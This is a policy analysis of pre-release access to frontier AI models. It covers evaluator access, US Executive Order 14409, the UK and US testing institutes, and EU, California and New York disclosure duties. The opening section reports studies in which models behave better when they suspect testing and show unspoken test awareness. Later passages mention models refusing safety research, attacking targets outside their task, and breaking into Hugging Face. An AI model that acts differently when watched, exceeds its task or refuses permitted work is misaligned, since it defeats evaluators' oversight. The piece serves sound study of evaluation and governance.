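Even full access to a developer's documents will not help evaluators much if the model recognised the developer's tests and behaved better in them. *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access* (May 2026), by Apollo Research with the research institute AVERI, argued that evaluators need to see and alter more of a model's workings to deal with this problem.

Apollo ran an experiment with OpenAI on how o3's suspicion of being tested affects its behaviour. When the researchers removed the model's remarks about being in a test from its reasoning, the rate of covert misbehaviour rose from 13.2% to 24.2%. When they inserted such remarks in a related comparison, the rate fell from 24.5% to 18.6%. Suspecting a test therefore made the model behave better. An evaluator with ordinary access could not have run this experiment, because it could have read the remarks but not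 edited them.

Some models may also recognise a test without mentioning it. Anthropic studied Claude Mythos Preview using probes, tools that detect particular patterns in a model's activations. It found unspoken awareness of being tested 6.5% of the time, compared with 0.8% for awareness that the model put into words. Another method, which translates activations into ordinary language, found signs of unspoken awareness 16% of the time. These figures depend on how accurately the tools interpret the activations, and a false alarm would look the same as a real suspicion. But they suggest that a chain of thought that doesn't mention a test is weak evidence that the model believes the situation is real.

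Apollo Research proposes that evaluators get access to at least the raw chain of thought, fine-tuning, versions with fewer safeguards, all relevant tools and the model's activations. If a developer has a way to reduce a model's awareness of being tested, Apollo says outside evaluators should be able to use an equivalent method. It also proposes that outside evaluators generally get whatever kinds of access the developer's own testers relied on, unless the developer can show that they don't need it.

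Many of these requests are less radical than the title suggests. Charnock and colleagues classify raw reasoning and versions with fewer safeguards as black-box access, and fine-tuning on the evaluator's own data as grey-box. The difficult requests are for activations and for a way to change how the model perceives its situation.

### Security, cost and possible remedies

Developers have good reasons to worry about deeper access. Charnock and colleagues note that an evaluator could use log-probabilities to work out details of a model's size and design, and that activations and gradients could help someone reconstruct parts of the model or even its weights. An evaluator who fine-tunes a model or studies its filters would also learn how to defeat its safeguards, and could misuse that knowledge or carelessly let someone steal it.

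Charnock and colleagues think developers can probably manage these risks with methods that other industries already use:

- An evaluator can send instructions through an API while the weights stay on the developer's servers.
- Accounts can expire automatically, give each person only the information needed for the work and keep a record of what that person did.
- Especially sensitive documents can stay in a review room at the developer's offices.
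- Non-disclosure agreements and agreed rules for the evaluation can limit what people do with what they learn.

None of these measures is enough alone. Keeping the weights on the developer's servers does not stop an evaluator from remembering how to bypass a filter, and a contract mostly provides a remedy after a leak. More ambitious tools are not yet ready for routine use at scale. Secure enclaves, for example, could let an evaluator study a model in a protected computing environment without exposing secrets, but everyone involved still has to be online at the same time. Apollo's proposal covers this subject only briefly, suggesting isolated environments for sensitive evaluations and leaving the technical details to researchers.

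In October 2026, Anthropic began giving a METR team employee-like access, which it announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). Anthropic explained that some safety information could help malicious actors or was commercially sensitive, so it would show this information to evaluators and let them publish evidence and reasoned conclusions. Evaluators learn much more this way, but METR's heavily redacted November assessment shows that little of the evidence may reach the public.

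A separate objection is that special access takes work. The developer has to build it, secure it and help outsiders to use it, and the staff who know how may be busy with the launch. Apollo's third proposal partly answers this, because it is mostly for access that the developer's own staff already have. Anthropic, for example, has suppressed the internal signs of test awareness in Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview, and found that some kinds of misbehaviour increased. Giving evaluators such a control should take less work than inventing one.

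A control of this kind may also be the best place to start when time is short. Apollo had only three days with GPT-6 Astra, too little for a serious study of its activations. With a control for test awareness, an evaluator could run its existing tests with and without that awareness suppressed and compare the results. The developer would not have to reveal any weights or activations. The evaluator would still need evidence that the control suppresses test awareness and does not change the model's behaviour in other ways.

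## Voluntary early access for the US and British governments

Neither the American nor the British government has a general legal power to demand a frontier model for testing before its release. Like METR and Apollo, both rely on voluntary arrangements with developers. Since August 2026 the US has had a second way to get models, a framework that officials drew up under Executive Order 14409, which President Trump signed in June.

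One reason for companies to take part is that government staff can compare a model's answers with classified information about weapons and hacking, which a non-profit usually can't do. A source told Axios that companies also want to stay in the government's "good graces" (*What Trump's AI framework means for China*, 2026). Officials have other powers over these companies and used some of them in the same month as the order.

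### The agreements with CAISI and the UK institute

CAISI is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), an agency of the US Commerce Department. It announced its first testing agreements, with Anthropic and OpenAI, in August 2024, according to MeriTalk. On 5 May 2026 it added Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. Meta was not among the five companies. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* says CAISI had also renegotiated the older agreements to match the Trump administration's directives.

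The agreements let CAISI evaluate models before and after public release and do related research. Developers often supply versions with some or all safeguards removed. Specialists from other agencies can join the tests, some of which can take place in classified environments. By May 2026 CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on models that were still unreleased.

The public learns little from this work. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes that the original agreements did not provide for public transparency about testing. For example, Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.6 mentions that CAISI had access to the model for a week but gives no results.

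The UK AI Security Institute, which the British government set up in 2023, also relies on voluntary access. Outsiders learn the terms of this access mainly from developers' system cards, which sometimes say how long a test lasted and which version of the model the institute received. The cards often include the institute's findings too. Developers have published its figures on how often Opus 4.6 refused to help with safety research and how often GPT-6 Astra attacked targets outside its assigned task.

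### Executive Order 14409, step by step

The order followed Anthropic's announcement in April 2026 that Claude Mythos Preview could find and exploit serious software flaws. An earlier draft asked developers for 90 days of access. Defense One's *Trump signs business-friendlier version of AI executive order* (2026) reports that the administration dropped that draft after companies complained of overregulation, and cut the period to 30 days in the version President Trump signed on 2 June. The Federal Register published the final text as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026).

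Section 3, on frontier models, gave officials 60 days to set up a benchmark and a framework. The Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) lead the work. The Commerce Department is only consulted, through the director of NIST. The order never mentions CAISI, which already had agreements with five developers, so CAISI has no guaranteed part in the new process.

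The lead agencies must develop a classified process for measuring the "advanced cyber capabilities" of AI models and set the threshold at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The definition does not include capabilities related to biological or chemical weapons, so a model that was very good at virology but poor at hacking would not be covered. The agencies can share their assessments with developers and researchers "as appropriate".

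The order gives "such a determination" to the director of the NSA, who must consult the National Cyber Director, the head of CISA and others. The wording is slightly ambiguous because the sentence before it tells officials to determine only the threshold. On a strict reading, the director sets the threshold, and some other official could decide whether a particular model has crossed it. Most commentators assume that the director decides both.

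A developer can ask the government whether a model it is still training is covered. Asking may be the only way to find out, because the developer can't run a classified benchmark itself. It can guess from public tests of hacking skill, but the strongest models already get the maximum score on some of those.

The developer can then give the government access for up to 30 days before it plans to release the model "to other trusted partners". Several news reports, including some by Axios and Fortune, instead describe the period as 30 days before public release, which can make a large difference to when access could begin.

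Suppose a developer plans to give a model to selected partners on 1 October and to everyone on 1 December. Under the order, the government could have access to it from 1 September. If the early-access period were counted back from the public release instead, the government's access would start on 1 November, a month after the partners'. By then a partner could have misused the model, or someone could have stolen a partner's login.

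The order sets 30 days as a maximum, so a developer that gave the government two days would still meet its terms. A full 30 days, or about 21 weekdays, would be longer than any testing window that outside evaluators are known to have had in 2025 or 2026. The order also does not cover a developer that releases a model to everyone at once, because the 30 days are counted back from the release to partners.

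The developer and the government "collaborate" to choose which partner organisations get the model early. The stated purpose is to promote secure innovation and protect critical infrastructure. Another part of the order mentions rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities as possible users of covered models for defence. The idea is that defenders can find and repair flaws in their systems before attackers get a similar tool.

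Nothing in section 3 of the order authorises "a mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for AI models. A developer that releases a covered model without showing it to the government does not break the order.

### The framework of August 2026

Officials finished the framework by the 1 August deadline. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had commented on a draft, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). On 4 August the White House went through the document with a larger group that included Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia, according to Forlini's *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (2026).

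The White House decided not to publish the framework. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported on 9 September that even the companies at the meeting could not scan or photograph the final version, so they have had to rely on memory. The framework was still secret on 13 October, when Conner's *The Many Open Questions* (2026) discussed which models it covers, who has seen it and whether it prevents developers from sharing models with other governments.

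What outsiders know comes mainly from people who attended the briefings. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) of 4 August gives the most detail:

- A covered model is a closed one with state-of-the-art capabilities that poses national security risks. The framework does not clearly define "state-of-the-art" or "national security risk".
- It leaves out open models, whose weights anyone can download, and places no restrictions on them after release.
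- During the government's 30-day review, the models stay in high-security environments. Employees' access is limited, and detailed logs record who uses the models.
- Officials from several parts of the administration take part, instead of a single office.
- At the meeting, officials reportedly encouraged companies to submit versions as close as possible to the one they would release.

The reported definition excludes open models, which the order does not mention, and refers to national security risks in general, while the order covers only cyber capability. A company might therefore not know whether a model with strong biology skills and moderate hacking skills is covered. One source told Axios that the government was in effect telling companies, "you know when you're making a new frontier model".

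The preference for late versions makes sense if officials want their results to apply to the finished product, but it may conflict with the timetable. A developer may still be training the model 30 days before it goes to partners, so it could have a nearly final version to share only in the last week or two. The government would then have as little time as other outside evaluators.

The framework also had no process for companies to publicly report incidents that happen before release. This gap was obvious after OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face during testing in July. On 9 October a new White House task force said developers must report security incidents with their models, according to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026).

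### The NSA's two roles and the choice of partners

The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the NSA both sets the standard and decides which models meet it. If the benchmark is faulty, nobody outside the process has both the access and the expertise to notice. A weak benchmark might miss a dangerous model, and a badly chosen threshold could delay the release of a harmless one.

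The Federation proposes that the Defense Department appoint independent assessors from among its federally funded research centres, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory and Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute. These centres have secure facilities and security experts, and their agreements with the government restrict outside work, so they would not rely on developers for money. Government agencies would still make the final decision. The proposal would add some delay. It would also solve only part of the problem, because the centres depend on the Defense Department, which includes the NSA, and so would be more independent of OpenAI than of the NSA. They could still catch technical errors, and the benchmark could stay classified.

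The order has no criteria for choosing trusted partners either. Early access lets a partner repair its software before others can attack it, and may give it an advantage over competitors. The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, gives a hypothetical example in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*. Under secret rules, the administration could approve early access for the Republican National Committee before an election and refuse it to the Democratic National Committee. Nobody outside the process could rule this out without seeing the criteria. The Federation of American Scientists wants NIST to publish criteria based on what a partner does. A power company could then see whether it qualifies, and a company that the government turned down could cite the criteria in an appeal.

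Secrecy could also reduce participation. People in the industry told Semafor that companies the White House did not brief may not volunteer for review because they know too little about it. The Congressional Research Service says a voluntary scheme leaves gaps if major developers stay out, the definition is narrow or the review is too short to find the risks.

### Whether the scheme is really voluntary

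Critics with quite different politics argue that the US now has a licensing system in practice. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, told Semafor that the administration was creating a "de facto licensing regime" out of public view. The Center for American Progress agrees and bases its case mostly on two events in June.

On 12 June, ten days after Trump signed the order, the Commerce Department applied export controls to Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5. The Brennan Center (2026) calls this a chaotic ban on foreigners using Fable 5. The Center for American Progress says the controls forced both models out of public access. Anthropic then worked with the government to improve security before the models returned.

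Two weeks later, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners instead of launching it openly as planned, because the government had asked it to. OpenAI said it did not believe this kind of process "should become the long-term default", according to RANE (2026). OpenAI got clearance for a broad launch on 8 July and launched the next day, 13 days after the limited release. As Tech Policy Press points out, the case also showed that nobody had defined when a review under the order starts, what could justify extending it or what happens when it expires. Tech Policy Press argues for a maximum period, after which the developer could release the model by default.

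It is also hard to tell from outside how much the government influences the choice of partners. OpenAI wrote that it had told the government which partners were taking part, while RANE wrote that the government had vetted them. In July, CNBC's *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026) reported that officials had begun dictating which organisations could use the newest models. A company has much more control if it chooses the partners and informs officials than if officials give it a list.

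The White House replies that it does not approve private companies' releases, and the order supports this. Just Security argues that the administration could not lawfully have created a licensing scheme without a statute anyway, and that courts would quickly have blocked any attempt. Developers also gain from taking part, for example by getting a say in the choice of trusted partners, according to the law firm Linklaters.

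There is also a good case for keeping some of the process secret. If the NSA published its hacking tests, developers might train on them, deliberately or by accident, and the scores would mean less. Attackers could also learn from detailed results which kinds of system a model is good at breaking into. These reasons apply much less to the rules on deadlines, extensions and partners. The order classifies the benchmarking process but not the framework. A White House official told Axios that the administration would not "broadcast" even unclassified material to everyone, which is more a statement of policy than a security reason.

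The two June cases predate the framework, so Anthropic can't have been punished for refusing to join it. The Center for American Progress also accepts that the action against Anthropic may have been legitimate. But the cases show that the government can restrict a model under other laws, and that a company will delay a launch when officials ask. If a company agrees to a request, the courts have little to rule on. The order is therefore accurately described as voluntary, but that doesn't show how free a developer feels to refuse.

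### Which government tests first

In August, companies did not know whether foreign governments could be trusted partners under the framework. That uncertainty soon affected the UK institute, which did not receive Claude Mythos 5.1 when Anthropic released it. Anthropic's announcement said the model was available only to "a set of U.S. organizations". The company added that it was working with the US government to extend access to partners in the US and abroad.

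On 24 September, Politico reported that the Office of the National Cyber Director, part of the White House, had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to keep new models from the UK AI Security Institute until the US had tested them. A British official confirmed the report to Bloomberg the next day. *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026) summarises both accounts. *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) reports that it was the second time in a month that Anthropic had not submitted a model to the institute.

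A senior official told Politico that the administration wanted to secure American systems before partners received the models. The official also said the administration made the request "because they're American companies" and that the US had followed this policy with every new frontier model. The UK institute still tested GPT-6 Astra before its launch on 3 September, so any such policy allowed British tests before release, at least once US tests had begun or finished.

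The order gives the US government access before "other trusted partners", so the request fits that sequence if the UK institute counts as one of those partners. But the order's partners are mainly organisations that would use a model to defend their own systems. The institute wants to find the model's faults, and its results are most useful before any partner has the model. If the US government used its full 30 days and the institute had to wait until the end, the institute's findings would come too late to affect the release to partners. They could still affect the public release if the developer left enough time between the two releases.

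A delay could harm developers as well as the British government. If the institute started later, a problem like the universal jailbreak it found in GPT-5.5 might remain in a model that partners were already using. CAISI might find the same problem, but it has fewer public results for outsiders to use in judging how likely that is.

On 11 October, the Telegraph reported that the White House had reversed its decision and that American companies could again let the institute test models before release. Representatives for Trump, OpenAI and Anthropic had not immediately responded to Reuters, whose account of the story ran in the Straits Times, so public evidence for the reversal is still limited. It is also unclear whether the US expects to finish its own tests first. On 13 October, Conner still listed sharing with foreign governments as one of the framework's unanswered questions.

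*UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban* (Butcher, 2026) reports that the British government was also preparing to call for international regulation of AI. Its early access to models had depended on the companies' consent and, for some weeks, on the US government's. A treaty or a British law could give it a firmer claim to that access, although a law would be hard to enforce against a company that chose not to offer its model in Britain.

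### The limits on CAISI's reports

CAISI lost influence in the US during the same period. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* reports that in April 2026 the White House removed CAISI's new director, the former Anthropic researcher Collin Burns, after four days, and that in May the Commerce Department took details of the three new testing agreements off its website.

On 9 June, the Wall Street Journal reported that officials had told CAISI to stop publishing its reviews of AI models. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* describes the instruction as a pause while the government carried out the executive order, and notes that the Journal relied on unnamed sources. On 26 June, Ted Budd, a Republican senator, responded to the report by writing to the National Cyber Director and the president's science adviser, asking them to let CAISI publish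 its research "to the extent possible" (Budd, 2026). His letter cites the Journal as its source for the instruction, so it is not independent confirmation.

CAISI's list of publications is better evidence of what happened next. According to NIST, CAISI published an assessment of GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai released on 16 June, and later one of GLM-5.3, which came out in August. The list also includes joint work with the UK institute, advice on preparing for incidents during AI training and testing, and draft guidance on measuring how much AI helps people with dangerous tasks. The centre now uses the abbreviation CAISSI, in line with a September order that made "Super Intelligence" the government's preferred term for AI (Compton, 2026, *Trump signs executive order rebranding AI as 'Super Intelligence'*).

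CAISI therefore did not stop publishing altogether. Either the pause was short or it did not cover this kind of work. Both Z.ai models had public weights, so the assessments revealed no American company's secrets. Budd had praised CAISI's earlier reports on Chinese models for helping businesses avoid unsafe products, and CAISI still publishes reports of that kind.

Before release, outsiders have no public government assessment of the leading American models. This was mostly true before June as well. CAISI had done more than 40 evaluations, but its list names only a few models, most of them Chinese. CAISI and the UK institute jointly tested an American model before its release when CAISI was still the US AI Safety Institute. The reported instruction may therefore have stopped few reports that CAISI was about to publish, but it made CAISI less likely to ever publish the others.

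The order could have a longer-lasting effect because it gives the main cyber assessment to an intelligence agency with a classified benchmark. Aya Ibrahim of the AI Now Institute points out that the public can't judge the quality or relevance of benchmarks it can't see. Outside researchers also can't repeat the tests on a released model, or compare the government's results with their own to check whether either side missed something.

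For now, the developer's system card is the most likely place for the public to learn what government testers found in an unreleased American model. The developer writes the card and can describe the findings in detail or only mention that a test took place.

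## What the law requires developers to tell regulators

The American and British testing arrangements are voluntary, but the EU and California already place legal duties on developers of the largest models, and New York will from 1 January 2027. Most of these duties concern documents. Only the EU lets a regulator order access to a model. Its executive, the European Commission, has been able to enforce such an order since August 2026.

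### Notifying the Commission

The EU's AI Act has extra rules for "general-purpose AI models with systemic risk", meaning models at least as capable as the most advanced ones. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, the Act presumes that a model is in this category if it was trained with more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (individual calculations). The Commission can also designate a model below that threshold if its capabilities or impact are equivalent.

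*Article 52* of the Act, in the European Commission's online edition, requires a developer to notify the Commission within two weeks of a model passing the threshold, or of it becoming known that the model will pass it. The second condition usually applies first, because developers normally know the approximate size of a training run before it starts. According to *Recital 112*, in the law firm Mishcon de Reya's copy of the Act's explanatory text, they plan runs carefully and allocate the computing power in advance.

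The notification must include the estimated amount of computing and how the developer estimated it, according to PPC Land's *Commission releases AI Act guidelines and Meta won't sign code of practice*. It can't include test results if the model doesn't exist yet.

A developer can argue in its notification that the model poses no systemic risk despite its size. If the Commission rejects the argument, the extra duties apply from the moment the model reached the threshold, including the time the developer spent waiting for an answer. The Commission must publish an up-to-date list of models with systemic risk, but it can protect trade secrets, and Article 52 sets no deadline for adding a new model.

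### The framework and the Model Report

The Act requires developers of these models to evaluate them, reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft. The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice is a voluntary way to show compliance. Meta refused to sign it. A company that doesn't sign has the same legal duties, but must persuade the Commission that its own methods are adequate.

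The Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, an online copy of the relevant part of the Code, contains the detailed rules. The first document due is a safety framework, which covers how the company assesses risks and what would stop it from releasing a model. The company must approve the framework within four weeks of notifying the Commission, and at least two weeks before launch. It then has five business days to give an unredacted copy to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces these rules. The framework estimates when the company will have a model that exceeds the highest risk level its models have reached so far, so the AI Office can get a forecast of dangerous capabilities before anyone has measured them.

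The second document, the Model Report, concerns a particular model. It includes:

- the results of the risk evaluations, with at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant one
- the reasons for considering the risks acceptable, and the conditions under which those reasons would no longer hold
- the system prompt, and how the company has used the model internally
- what access outside evaluators had, and any reports from them that confidentiality agreements allow the company to share
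- how the company plans to develop the model over the next six months

This is much more than most system cards contain, but the AI Office may get it too late to influence the release. The report is due by the time the developer places the model on the EU market, so it can arrive on launch day. If the AI Office believes the developer is acting in good faith, the full report can come up to 15 business days later. In that case the developer must promptly send an interim report with its reasons for releasing the model, but it doesn't have to include the full test results.

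Developers must give the AI Office an unredacted Model Report unless national security law requires redactions. This exception could matter for American models, because the US government's main test of hacking ability is classified. A developer might know that its model had crossed the American threshold but be unable to tell the AI Office.

The timing is stricter for updates. If a developer deliberately changes a model in a way that undermines its earlier safety case, the developer must reassess the risks and update the report before releasing the change. It must also normally update the report every six months for its most capable models.

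### Independent evaluation and its exceptions

The Act requires evaluation but doesn't require outsiders to do it. Under the Code, a company must do its own tests and also have qualified independent evaluators test the model for each systemic risk.

One of the two exceptions covers a model that is "similarly safe or safer" than a model that has already been through the process. To qualify, the new model must score no higher on relevant benchmarks, apart from minor gains that don't materially increase the risk, and must not introduce a materially different route to harm. A cheaper, weaker version of an existing model could qualify, but a model with much better hacking skills could not qualify for cyber risk.

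The other exception is for a company that can't find a qualified evaluator despite starting its search early, for example with a public call open for 20 business days. A company that starts looking a week before launch and finds that METR is busy would not qualify. The company must also take the missing evidence into account when it decides whether the risk is acceptable.

Under the Code, an evaluator counts as independent only if it does not depend on the developer for money, operations or management, and reaches its conclusions free from the developer's control. METR refuses payment, which helps it meet the financial condition. It is harder to tell whether OpenAI's power to block some of METR's conclusions is compatible with independence, because the Code requires that evaluators be free in reaching conclusions but does not clearly give pre-release evaluators a right to publish them.

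Evaluators who get free access after release have a firmer right to publish their findings. If they follow the company's rules for disclosing vulnerabilities, the company can normally delay publication by no more than 30 business days. Under the Code, this access should include the chain of thought and the version of the model with the fewest safeguards, if they exist.

### What "appropriate" access means

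The Code requires developers to give evaluators "adequate" access to a model. Evaluators should get its chains of thought, activations and gradients, as well as versions with few safeguards, "as appropriate". They must also have enough time, normally at least 20 business days.

The Code's glossary defines "appropriate" as suitable and necessary for assessing or reducing systemic risk. A company can meet this standard through best practice, the state of the art or more innovative methods. Best practice means the methods that developers accept as the best available, and the state of the art goes further. Charnock and colleagues suggest that their access levels AL1 to AL3 correspond to these three categories, but their interpretation has no official status.

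The developer chooses its method and must be able to justify that choice if the AI Office asks, but it does not need the office's approval before testing starts. The AI Office can later disagree, and the Commission can fine the developer for breaking the Act. Only the Court of Justice of the European Union can interpret the Act authoritatively.

This gives developers some influence over the standard they have to meet. If they all gave evaluators three days with a filtered model, they might come to call that best practice. The Code limits this by stating that appropriate measures will often require at least the state of the art. A company would also struggle to justify denying outsiders a tool that its own staff had found necessary.

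### The Commission's powers since August 2026

The rules took effect for new models on 2 August 2025, and developers have until August 2027 to comply for models already on the market before that date. The Commission could not enforce the rules for the first year. The EU has postponed some other parts of the Act, including rules for certain high-risk AI systems, but Xinhua's *EU to expand enforcement of AI Act from August 2* (2026) reports that enforcement for general-purpose models went ahead on schedule.

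Under *Article 91*, the European Commission can now demand a developer's documents and any other information it needs to check compliance. Under *Article 92*, the AI Office can evaluate a model itself to investigate systemic risks, or when documents are not enough to check compliance. It must first consult the AI Board, which represents the member states. The Office can choose to begin with a "structured dialogue" about the company's tests and safeguards.

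*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) specifies what access the European Commission can order a company to provide. This includes the model's weights, its source code, the computers that host it and every level of access that the company's employees have. The Commission can also require the company to switch off logging of what the testers do when this is necessary to keep the evaluation confidential. No outside evaluator is known to have had access this broad before a model's release.

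The Commission can appoint outside experts to do the work. It must consider any contracts they had with developers over at least the previous 12 months. The evaluators with the most experience of unreleased models are the most likely to have such contracts, though this requirement does not automatically exclude a group such as METR.

*The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) reports that the Commission can evaluate models before release. Article 92 does not specify when an evaluation must take place. The implementing regulation also lets the Commission keep a model off the market as an urgent interim measure if there is a risk of serious damage and initial evidence that the developer has broken the Act. That power would be of little use if the Commission could act only after release.

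Fines can reach 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of €20 billion, the maximum would be €600 million.

The AI Office took the first known formal step on 24 August 2026, when it sent information requests to developers. According to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, developers of models with systemic risk also had to answer questions about their extra duties. An information request is an early step and does not mean the office has found wrongdoing. The office has also opened channels for complaints and whistleblowers.

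The office has only 36 people in its evaluation unit, according to Stan (2026), *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*. The chairs who led the drafting of the Code's safety chapter had supported a proposal for 100 people in the AI safety unit alone.

### California's SB 53

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, took effect on 1 January 2026. It covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, ten times the EU threshold. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million have heavier duties. They must publish a safety framework, review it every year and publish any important change within 30 days.

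The law does not require developers to notify the state when they start training a model. The state may first learn of the model from summaries that large developers must send to the California Office of Emergency Services, describing their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use. Developers send these every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that they choose. This duty applies while staff are using a model that the public doesn't have, a period that most release rules don't cover. However, a summary may contain little about any particular model, and the office has no power to test the model.

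A developer must publish a transparency report before or when it deploys a new model or a substantially modified version. The report covers the model's intended uses and restrictions. Large developers must also summarize their catastrophic-risk assessments and explain to what extent outside evaluators were involved, though they don't have to involve any. The law also prohibits materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk.

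Developers have 15 days to report a critical safety incident to the Office of Emergency Services. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours. The definition of an incident is fairly narrow and includes stolen weights or loss of control that lead to death or injury, harm from a catastrophic risk, and some cases in which a model deceives its developer to get around controls. The Code's categories are broader, and its deadlines are two days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, 10 for a death and 15 for other serious harm.

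The July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's models shows why the definition matters. A serious cyberattack by a model falls within the Code's five-day category even if nobody gets hurt. Under California's law, one that injured nobody would probably count only if it caused catastrophic damage or involved certain kinds of deception. *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026) reports that Brando Benifei, who led the European Parliament's work on the AI Act, complained that the EU had learned of the break-in from a company blog post. The break-in happened just before the Commission's enforcement powers began.

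California's attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation by a large developer. The incident reports and internal-use summaries are exempt from the state's public-records law.

### New York's RAISE Act

New York's governor signed the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act, or RAISE Act, in December 2025, on the understanding that the legislature would amend it. The 2026 amendments brought it much closer to SB 53, with the same 10²⁶ threshold and $500 million revenue limit. They also removed a ban on deploying a model that would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm, though New York can still punish a company for failing to publish the required information.

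From 1 January 2027, large developers will have to publish a framework and transparency reports, and send summaries of risk from internal use to a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services. The main difference from California is the deadline for reporting incidents. Developers will have 72 hours from when they learn of an incident or have good reason to believe it happened. The maximum penalty is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

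### The duties side by side

The table lists the duties roughly in the order they fall due. Duties marked "Code" apply to companies that have signed the Code. "State" means California now and New York from January 2027.

| Duty | Trigger | Deadline | Recipient | Content | Public sees it? | Regulator informed before release? | Regulator gets the model? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU notification | Model passes 10²⁵ operations, or will | 2 weeks | Commission | Computing estimate; any argument against the status | Only an entry on a list | **Yes** | No |
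| EU framework (Code) | Notification | Approved within 4 weeks and at least 2 weeks before launch; sent within 5 business days | AI Office | Risk limits, safeguards, forecasts | Summary, if necessary | **Yes** | No |
| State framework | Being a large developer | Yearly review; changes published within 30 days | Public | Risk limits, safeguards | Yes | About the company, not a particular model | No |
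| State internal-use summaries | Assessment of risk from internal use | Every 3 months, or another reasonable schedule | California's emergency office; New York's new office | Summary of the assessment | No | **Yes**, if the assessment comes first | No |
| EU independent evaluation (Code) | Risk assessment before launch | Before launch | Outside evaluators | Model access, information, time | Not necessarily | Not directly | No, only evaluators do |
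| EU Model Report (Code) | Launch in the EU | Launch; full report up to 15 business days later | AI Office | Test results, safeguards, reasons for release | Summary, if necessary | Not necessarily | No |
| State transparency report | New or substantially modified model | Launch | Public | Uses, risk assessments, role of outside evaluators | Yes | Not necessarily | No |
| EU incident report (Code) | Serious incident | 2 to 15 days | AI Office; national authorities where applicable | Harm, causes, response | No | If the incident comes first | No |
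| California incident report | Critical safety incident | 15 days; 24 hours for imminent danger | Emergency office; an appropriate authority for imminent danger | Description of the incident | No | If the incident comes first | No |
| New York incident report | Critical safety incident | 72 hours | New York's new office | Description of the incident | No | If the incident comes first | No |
| EU information request | Commission request | Set in the request | Commission | Documents and answers | No | Possible | No |
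| EU model evaluation | Commission decision | Set in the decision | Commission or its experts | Access to the model | No | Possible | **Yes** |

### One model from training decision to launch

Suppose a company with annual revenue of $2 billion has signed the Code but has never trained a model large enough to fall under these rules. On Monday 11 January 2027, it approves a training run of 2 × 10²⁶ operations for a model it will launch worldwide on 1 September.

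- **25 January:** The company must notify the Commission, because it has known for two weeks that the model will pass the EU threshold.
- **1 February:** Training starts. At a steady speed over 90 days, the model passes the EU threshold after four and a half days and the American states' threshold after 45.
- **22 February:** The company must have approved its framework, if it notified the Commission on the last permitted day. The AI Office must have a copy by 1 March.
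- **1 June:** Staff start using the model, and the company assesses the risks.
- **30 June:** The company sends its quarterly summary to California and New York.
- **4 August:** Outside evaluators need access by this date to have 20 business days before the launch.
- **1 September:** The company launches the model, publishes its transparency report and gives the AI Office its Model Report.
- **22 September:** The full Model Report is due, if the AI Office accepted an interim one at launch.

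The Commission first learns of the model on 25 January, more than seven months before launch. California and New York first learn of it on 30 June, nine weeks before launch, if the summary identifies the model. Otherwise they may learn of it when the public does, at launch on 1 September. The US government may get early access under Executive Order 14409, but only if the company volunteers.

If the company had waited until the model passed the EU threshold, its notification would have been due on 19 February, only 25 days later. It matters more whether the Commission uses the months before launch to ask for information or access. Without such a request, the Commission has the company's computing estimate and framework but may not see the model's test results until launch day.

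A developer would have to notify EU regulators of a training run that used 5 × 10²⁵ operations, but neither state law would apply to the model. This difference could matter more as developers get better at training capable models with less computing.

### The EU's wait for Claude Mythos

The Commission's dealings with Anthropic in 2026 show that being notified about a model is very different from getting access to it. The EU got access to Claude Mythos 5 after five months of negotiations, according to BDM's *Après cinq mois de négociations, l’UE accède enfin à Claude Mythos 5* (2026).

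US export controls complicated the talks. When the controls led Anthropic to halt access to the model in June, the Commission said they should not be discriminatory, according to Euronews' *US export controls on Anthropic 'should not be discriminatory,' EU Commission warns* (2026). Later that month, Anthropic got permission to restore Mythos 5 to some organisations, but Euronews' *Anthropic cleared to restore Mythos 5 to certain US organisations* (2026) mentions only American ones.

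On 10 September, the Commission announced that the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, had access to Mythos 5, as Boursorama's *L'UE peut enfin accéder à Mythos* (2026) reports. By then, selected partners had been able to use the model for three months, according to Euronews' *The EU got access to Anthropic's most powerful model, months later* (2026). ENISA was also testing GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI had launched a week earlier.

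More than five weeks before the announcement, the Commission had gained the power to order access, but the reports describe a negotiated agreement. ENISA, which helps Europe defend its computer systems, has a different job from the AI Office, and its access does not mean that the AI Office has checked whether Anthropic complies with the Act.

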